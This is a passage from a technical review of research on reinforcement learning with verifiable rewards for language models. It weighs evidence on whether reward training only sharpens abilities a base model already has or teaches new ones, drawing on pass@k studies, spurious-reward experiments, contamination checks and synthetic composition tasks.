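The limit of about one bit per rollout may not apply to the agents that Silver and Sutton propose. Thinking Machines Lab says the limit may hold only for policy gradients, since an algorithm that learns a world model could extract more from each episode. If an agent runs a program and gets a 200-token error message, GRPO uses only the final pass-or-fail result. An agent that also learned to predict the message would have 200 more tokens to learn from, as in pre-training. AlphaGo Zero also learned from more than the result of the game, because its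 search gave it a target for every move.

### The cost of a rare solution

A learner can become much more capable while receiving very little information from outside, so the small number of bits in a reward doesn't rule out RL leading a model to new solutions. In one sense, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's games against itself added no information about chess. AlphaZero still needed 44 million games to work out what the rules implied. A mathematics problem likewise determines its own answer, but finding it can take a great deal of computation.

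The count is more useful for estimating how many attempts a new solution takes. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, each success carries about 20 bits, enough to single out the successful attempt from a million. If R1-Zero had used all 5.3 million of its rollouts on such problems, it would have found about five solutions and received 113 bits in total.

By the standard of the 13-parameter experiment, 113 bits is not negligible. But DeepSeek would have needed 512 chips for eight days to get that much, and nearly all of that time would have been spent on failed attempts. RL needs much less compute if something else first raises the success rate, such as text that demonstrates part of the method, an easier version of the problem, or a better way of choosing what to try.

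## 2025: evidence that reward training sharpens what the model could already do

If RL takes so many attempts to find a rare solution, most of its gains should come from solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested this by giving base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and generally went on to solve more problems.

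### How the curves cross

A pass@k crossover can occur when RL makes a model better at one problem and worse at another. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 28 | 50.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |
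| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model solves A almost at once and then gains nothing from further attempts.

Training could plausibly produce this pattern. In groups of eight rollouts, the base model would solve A at least once in 34% of groups and B in only 8%, so most of the early signal comes from A. If the two problems call for different approaches, updates that favor A's approach can make B's less likely. Once the model stops solving B, it earns no reward there that could reinforce B's approach.

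### The comparison

Yue and colleagues took most of their RL-trained models from other groups, which had published them.

| Field | Starting models | RL training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 12,000 problems, 832 steps | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
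| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Geometry problems with diagrams | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

They added three stronger RL-trained models: Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B for mathematics, and DeepCoder-14B for programming.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples. They set the sampling temperature to 0.6 after finding that the base model got worse above 1.0, while the RL-trained model changed little. They sampled each token only from the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. Most responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

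The curves crossed in all three fields. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the stronger RL-trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as k increased.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved four more, and the RL-trained model alone solved one.

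Differences this small could be partly luck. If training had changed nothing, all four differences on AIME would still favor the base model one time in 16. The stronger evidence is that the differences favor the base model across many tests and models.

### What happened as training went on

For a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 similar ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved as GRPO training continued.

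| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

By the end of training, pass@256 on the held-out problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. This drop is much larger than the one on AIME and harder to attribute to chance. Early in training, however, the drop was small, and on MATH500 the trained model was slightly ahead.

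The other algorithms gave similarly mixed results. All six tested, including GRPO, ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, but only three did on the held-back problems. The paper's claim that base models consistently do better at large k is therefore too strong for its own data.

The run also repeated its training problems many times, since 450 steps at 128 problems per step amount to about 29 passes through the training set. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the others. This repetition may have caused some of the lost coverage, and a larger supply of problems might have reduced the loss.

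Yue and colleagues tried several remedies. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped a little at large k. A penalty for drifting from the base model barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so reduced variety in token choice explains only part of the loss.

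Even where RL worked, it left much of the base model's potential unused. On the held-out problems, every algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Perfect sharpening would close that gap by training the model to solve each of those problems on the first attempt.

### Perplexity and distillation

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's chains of thought. They measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token:

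perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | everything before it)).

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. Lower perplexity means that the base model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that it gave every token a probability of 1. The comparison used 16 responses from each model for two AIME problems. The RL-trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most typical responses, as expected if RL sharpens what the base model could already do.

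This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average, which can hide one decisive step. Suppose a chain of 1,000 tokens contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. The base model would almost never write that chain, but the token adds 13.8 to the total loss and only 0.0138 to the average, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%.

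Distillation gave a different result. After DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, the model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect new abilities when a model gains them. But R1 is a far larger model that had itself been trained with RL, so RL may have helped produce those abilities.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

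Pass@k counts any correct final answer as a success, including a lucky one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this overstates how well base models reason. They propose CoT-pass@k, which uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

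The two measures can differ greatly. If a model gets the right answer in 20 of 1,024 attempts but reasons correctly in only two of them, its pass@100 is 87% and its CoT-pass@100 is 19%.

Wen and colleagues had too many chains to read by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, to judge them. The model checked each chain three times for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and approved or rejected it each time. Wen and colleagues report separate results for chains approved at least once, at least twice and all three times. They also inspected difficult cases themselves.

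Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. With ordinary pass@k, they found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. Under CoT-pass@k, the RL-trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023 because the base model solved those problems correctly within a few attempts. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap, RL brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training did not suit this test, which contains many physics problems and answers that are not whole numbers.

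In one of their examples, an AIME problem about a rhombus, the base model wrongly treated the figure as a square and still reached the correct answer, 480. In another AIME problem, it set up a volume formula incorrectly, showed no further calculation and gave the correct answer, 104.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favors sound reasoning. Let c be the share of chains that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed chain. In a large group, the average advantages are

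correct chains: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ, flawed chains: −c(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. As long as α is larger than β, training makes correct chains more common on average.

This explains how rewarding answers can improve reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The proof requires the group to contain correct chains already, so it fits sharpening and expansion equally well. It also covers only the training problems and, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee gains on new ones.

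### Hand checks against a model judge

Yue and colleagues had anticipated that a model could reach the right answer by luck, so they read some chains themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where a correct answer is most likely to be a guess. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25.

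The AIME 2024 test excluded problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a correct chain of thought for five of six problems, not counting one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six. This amounts to a small CoT-pass@k test with human judges, and the RL-trained model showed no advantage.

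Human judges can be lenient too. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution that they classify as correct, although it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem is about how many residents of a town own four kinds of item. The model gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 where its own formula requires 905. The errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict judge would reject the chain because of the errors.

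The model judge may err in the other direction by rejecting short solutions that a mathematician would accept, because it treats missing steps as a fault. It may also prefer the long, explicit style in which it was trained. Checking three times reduces random errors but not a consistent preference. Wen and colleagues call the judge fallible and acknowledge that they tested few RL-trained models.

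The two results also come from different models, so they could both be right. The hand checks on AIME involved a 7-billion-parameter model trained on fairly easy problems, whereas DAPO-Qwen-32B is larger and had stronger training.

Yue and colleagues also found that the curves crossed in programming, where lucky answers are rare, so luck can't fully explain the crossing. But Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model whose developers reported a lasting lead over its base model on a later version of LiveCodeBench.

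### Rewards that carry no information

Experiments with deliberately useless rewards provided a different kind of evidence for sharpening. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
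| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the ability behind that gain must have been in the model already. The gains mostly disappeared in other model families, with Llama and OLMo models improving little or getting worse when the reward was random or wrong.

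Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run it. These answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

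Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the extra mathematical training, also did worse with code, and training with correct rewards made it use code less.

It is harder to explain why random rewards favor any habit at all, since their advantages cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move while the program reuses a batch of rollouts. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but downward pushes stop having an effect at 72%. A token that starts at 10% is limited in both directions, at 12% and 8%. Clipping therefore tilts training toward tokens that were already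 likely. When they switched it off, random rewards no longer reliably produced gains, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Others dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, mentions work that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that useless rewards helped a Llama model on two of the task types tested but not on the others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The effect seems to depend more on what a model has learned about a task than on whether it is a Qwen model.

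Correct rewards are still useful. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, they also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code at first, but the model then used code less often as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was learning something real. Correct rewards also helped models that gained nothing from random ones.

### One training problem, or none

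*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested how few problems RL needs. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem raised its average over several mathematics tests by 17.8 points. Four problems worked as well as a set of about 1,200. One problem can't teach a model the mathematics in all those tests, so most of the improvement must come from better use of abilities the model already had.

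The result was weaker on other models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points from training on one problem, 9.4 from four, and clearly more from the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained fewer points and trained less stably, although training on one or a few problems still worked as well as using the full set. Shao and colleagues found that one-problem training often brought no gain in other model families.

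Some of the improvement needs no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. With the default prompt, the model evidently scores below its ability.

Changing how a program picks tokens can also sharpen a model's output. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power before rescaling, so a choice of 60% against 40% becomes 84% against 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the apparent RL gains on MATH500 largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach with greedy decoding and no chat template.

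Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing trained models with baselines that are too low. They argue that RL should at least beat standard prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

### Test problems in the training data

Qwen may be sensitive to prompts because it had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH500 problems word for word when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A model can rarely do this by guessing, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems in pre-training. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

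Shao and colleagues' results on AIME fit this explanation. On the 2024 competition, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The competition has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem. The 2025 problems may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

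*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This would still be a kind of sharpening, but of memory. This explanation can't easily account for the effect of writing Python, and Shao and colleagues found that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. However, it stopped using code when they reworded the problems. Both habits and memories seem to contribute, but nobody has established how much each does.

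Contamination also affects the pass@k comparison. A base model that has half-memorized an answer may produce it once in several hundred attempts, which would count as coverage. The base model's unexplained 104 on AIME 2024 could be such a case. Wen and colleagues therefore give more weight to AIME 2025, where the RL-trained model's lead under CoT-pass@k was especially clear. The safest evidence for Yue and colleagues' position is again LiveCodeBench, whose 279 problems date from August 2024 to January 2025.

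In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested RL on two tasks in which each problem has exactly one best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. RL improved scores under several reward designs, but often by strengthening superficial shortcuts rather than teaching new strategies. Scores can therefore rise without the model learning a new strategy, even when memorized answers are not the cause.

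### A small replication in 2026

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a pass@k test on 30 mathematics problems. Before RL, Qwen3-14B solved 20 of them at least once in 64 attempts. After RL it solved 19, and none of the ten it had failed before. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. Verma concluded that RL "sharpens" and "does not expand", and therefore canceled a longer training run.

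Verma calls the finding decisive for this one set-up but not a universal theorem, and notes that 30 problems don't give a tight estimate. The single lost problem is almost no evidence, since chance can easily decide whether a model solves a problem that it gets right about once in 64 attempts. The ten unsolved problems are better evidence but still weak, because even if RL had made a quarter of such problems solvable, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none in a sample of ten. A run that improved pass@1 by only 2.1 points is also a poor test of what more successful training can do.

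In another measurement from the same checkpoint, Verma compared the probabilities that the model gave to 2,048 tokens before and after RL. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, mostly where the original model's predictions had been uncertain. This fits the view that RL selects among continuations that were already plausible under the original model. Because so much of the change is in so few tokens, an average such as perplexity can miss the changes that matter.

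The checkpoint's score on AIME, which was not one of its training tasks, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, a far larger change than any in the pass@k test. RL with LoRA left a similar model's score roughly unchanged, so the drop may come from how the training updated the parameters rather than from RL itself.

### Beyond small open models

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters. Most studies of RLVR have the same limit on model size, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the cost of training. Outsiders also don't have access to the pre-RL versions of models such as o1.

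Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run was also much shorter than R1-Zero's training, with about 460,000 rollouts on 2,000 problems compared with 5.3 million rollouts. They limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They suspect that current methods fail to do this because they don't explore effectively, since almost everything a model tries comes from habits it learned in pre-training. They suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as remedies. ProRL, which used longer training, and later experiments on combining skills have tested some of these ideas.

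The warnings about single-attempt scores, prompts and contamination apply to models of any size. Pre-training probably matters at every size too, since RL starts from a pre-trained model. It is much less certain that RL can't take larger models beyond what their base models could already do. Larger models may solve more problems by luck or memory, but they also give RL more partial successes to build on, and experiments with small models can't show which effect is stronger.

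## 2025 to 2026: experiments in which reward training added a skill

Base models may overtake their RL-trained versions at large k only because the training was too short or its problems too similar. *ProRL*, which Liu, Diao and colleagues released in May 2025, tried a much longer run on a wider mix of tasks. In long runs, the penalty for drifting from a reference model grows as the model changes, and can eventually stop it from changing further. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty still discourages sudden changes but no longer limits the total change.

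Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that this let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed over many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, say the improvement was in tasks the base model did poorly on, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that a large, varied training set makes it hard to work out why RL found a new strategy. Unknown pre-training data makes it similarly hard to tell whether a skill is new, since the data may have included it. Later studies have therefore used invented tasks and controlled which skills the model had before RL.

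### From two functions to five

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform a string of characters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't infer from the names what they did. For example, func_16 drops any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts each character between the marks « and ».

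Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and applying func_15 to that gives "«a»«b»". In the opposite order, func_15 gives "«a»«a»«b»", and func_16 leaves this unchanged because no two adjacent characters are the same. To solve a nested problem, the model has to apply the inner function first, then apply the outer function to the result.

Before RL, Yuan and colleagues taught the model only single functions. The model reasoned about examples while it could see each function's program code. They kept the correct chains of thought, removed the code from the prompts and trained the model on these edited examples, so it had to remember what each function name meant. They then trained it with GRPO on problems that gave only the names, rewarding correct final strings. The nested test problems used a different set of functions from the nested training problems.

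| Training after the single functions | Two functions nested | Three functions nested |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at once. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same training problems, a method that resembles STaR, barely helped.

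On pairs of functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On problems with five functions, the lead of a model trained on single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The expansion reading predicts this growing lead. The starting model could already solve most pairs given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. Practice on those pairs then carried over to deeper problems that the model had almost never solved.

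RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On problems with three nested functions, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored the nesting. After RL on pairs of functions, none did, and the most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly.

Some of the improvement carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game from the experiments on reasoning habits. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to nest functions but not Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

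### Practice on the parts and practice on the whole

RL on separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such training gives the model no reason to learn to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks helped with individual skills more than practice on individual skills helped with combined tasks. It recommends multi-step problems over isolated drills.

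Longer problems also test whether a model can carry out more steps, so success on them doesn't prove that it has learned to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two abilities by representing each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. The tree for (a + b) × (c + d) has one operation in each branch, whereas the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) has two in the right branch and none in the left. After RL, models could handle more numbers and tree shapes missing from their training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones, even at the same depth.

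*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of chains with two. Without those examples, RL brought no gain, even though the model had learned each type of calculation.

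### Sudden success after hundreds of steps

DELTA, a collection of programming tasks built by Sun and colleagues, includes problems on which the base model's success rate was as close to zero as their sampling could measure. These problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. A solution is a small program that removes colors from the front of the tape, adds colors to the end, and decides which robots to accept. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and wrote new problems, so no model could have seen them in pre-training.

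In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Training with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. Partial credit may have stopped helping because a program can pass many tests without recognizing the sequence. For instance, it can accept every robot when most tests call for acceptance.

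But a few programs now passed every test. Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and for about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

They call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress. Feedback may partly explain it, since more frequent successes give GRPO more to learn from. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of the 48 problems has a successful rollout on average, compared with about 39 at 10%.

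The model also reached near-complete mastery when it started with practice on a related family, in which programs recognize repeating color patterns, instead of with partial credit. Practice on a family of similar difficulty that treats the colors as binary digits did not have this effect. On a harder family, the model did not write a single fully correct program, even with partial credit.

Replaying earlier successful solutions made the jump happen sooner but slowed the learning that followed. Showing the model its failed test cases also helped it start learning sooner, though training became less stable.

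In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. It already solved a few of the basic problems, so Sun and colleagues could use the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practiced separately, compared with almost none before RL. This is much better than the result in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine than mathematical strategies because a programmer can often merge two modules.

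Success rates stayed below 10% on the hardest versions of the practiced problems. They were near zero on problems that called for a different idea, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

### The edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained networks with 100 million parameters from scratch to control all of their training. The training data were computer-generated arithmetic stories set in places such as zoos and schools. They measured a problem's difficulty by its number of operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so correct answers reached through faulty steps could not inflate pass@k.

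Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on problems with two to ten operations, then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations). On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems with 15–20 operations.

The researchers use "edge of competence" for problems that the base model usually fails but can solve with enough attempts. Easier problems leave training nothing to add when the model gets many attempts (large k), and much harder ones produce too few rewards. A developer can find the edge by keeping problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, then repeating the test as the model improves.

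Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles their results with Yue and colleagues', because pre-training already covers standard mathematics and programming well. That can't be the whole explanation. In Yue and colleagues' controlled run, the base model left almost a third of the held-out problems unsolved, so there was room to improve, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. The training problems may not have been at the right difficulty for the unsolved ones, or the lack of variety may have done harm.

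### What pre-training has to supply

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pre-training data used one of the story settings. Pre-training included long problems in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. RL then used both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the skills did not transfer to it. At 1%, RL raised pass@128 in the new setting by up to 60 points and worked even on problems with 20 operations. Although 1% is a small share, it amounted to 100 million of the 10 billion pre-training tokens.

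They also compared RL with mid-training, which here meant next-token prediction on solutions with 11–14 operations. To equalize the compute, they counted RL as

T = (5/3) · N · r · L,

where T is the equivalent number of text tokens, N is the number of problems, r is the number of rollouts per problem, and L is the length of each rollout. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, a single problem costs as much as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

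Spending most of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. On problems with 15–20 operations, spending 80% on RL worked better. Combining mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems. Mid-training taught the model to handle moderately long problems, and RL extended that ability to longer ones.

Training on solutions doesn't always help at large k, however. Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to checkpoints saved partway through pre-training and found that it could improve reasoning even at a fairly early stage. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that direct RL could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at higher k, while fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RL tended to sharpen the model's output. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had already narrowed the range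 of approaches the model would try. The experiments used only 32 attempts per problem, so they can't show whether the checkpoints could have matched the gains without RL if given more attempts.

### Shortcuts that nobody taught

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task in which a program can check every step a model writes. The task uses an artificial grammar with 20 symbols. Suppose its rules allow dff to become b, ae to become c, and bc to become a. The string dffae then shrinks to a in three steps:

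dffae → bae → bc → a.

They trained a small Transformer from scratch on random chains of such steps, in both directions. In RL, the model had 256 tokens to reduce a long string to the symbol it came from. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format, so a solution with steps that broke the grammar's rules could still earn it. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than 256 tokens.

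A program sorted the steps into four kinds:

- A primitive step applies one rule, such as dff → b.
- A macro step does the work of several successive rules at once, such as bae → a.
- A parallel step applies independent rules together, such as dffae → bc.
- A spurious step has no justification in the grammar.

The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. Its early successes relied on primitive steps. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500, and parallel steps became common later. The model also reused the macros it had found, so it was accumulating methods rather than finding a new lucky shortcut each time.

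Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first, then leveled off. It also produced shortcuts, but many were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failures. In a group of G rollouts with n successes, suppose that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures. GRPO favors it in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

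If a spurious step appears in one of two successes and four of six failures, the difference between the two rates is 1/2 − 4/6 ≈ −0.17, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Fine-tuning on correct solutions discards the failures and trains the model on every step of the successful rollout, including the spurious one. This may also help explain why such fine-tuning did so badly with Yuan and colleagues' string functions.

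Pre-training mattered here too. RL found macros readily when the pre-training chains contained several shrinking steps in a row, but found almost none when the same share of shrinking steps was more scattered. The model apparently needed to have seen short stretches of the procedure that RL later compressed.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and the task of simplifying logical circuits. Fine-tuning taught the model to remove one logic gate at a time, using invented names for the gates. RL then rewarded correct final answers given within 128 tokens. On four levels of circuits too long for the one-gate method, the model after RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

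All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. One such shortcut was A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) → A, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". B ⊕ B is always false, so it can be dropped. The model applied such shortcuts to new variable names, and in seven of nine cases it also used a related shortcut that training had never required. It never used a structurally different shortcut, (X and Y) or X → X, in the 11 circuits where that would have helped.

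The token limit makes these results harder to interpret. The base model failed partly because its method was too long to fit, and with a higher limit it might have solved the same problems step by step. RL clearly taught the model shorter methods, but this doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it could not have solved before at any length.

### Objections to these results

The most obvious objection is that the tasks are artificial. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real reasoning are harder to separate and combine in more varied ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, and used them to train models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On chains of three problems, the smallest model averaged 69.4% accuracy over eight attempts, compared with 40.3% after RL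 on single problems. The largest averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Scores also rose on standard tests. However, sharpening alone can raise average accuracy, so these results don't show that the models learned to solve problems their base models couldn't.

A more specific concern about DELTA is that partial rewards let the model learn when it was getting closer to a solution, much like a combination lock that reveals the position of the first wrong choice. But Sun and colleagues never showed the model a correct program, and the last and longest part of training used only the all-or-nothing reward. Their result is therefore good evidence that RL can lead a model to solutions it almost never reaches alone, as long as the task offers a way to measure progress, which many tasks don't.

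Yuan and colleagues count a combination of old skills as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Critics can argue that such a combination isn't really new, but the definition seems reasonable, since most mathematical proofs combine known techniques. The right combination can also be very hard to find by sampling, because there can be so many possible sequences.

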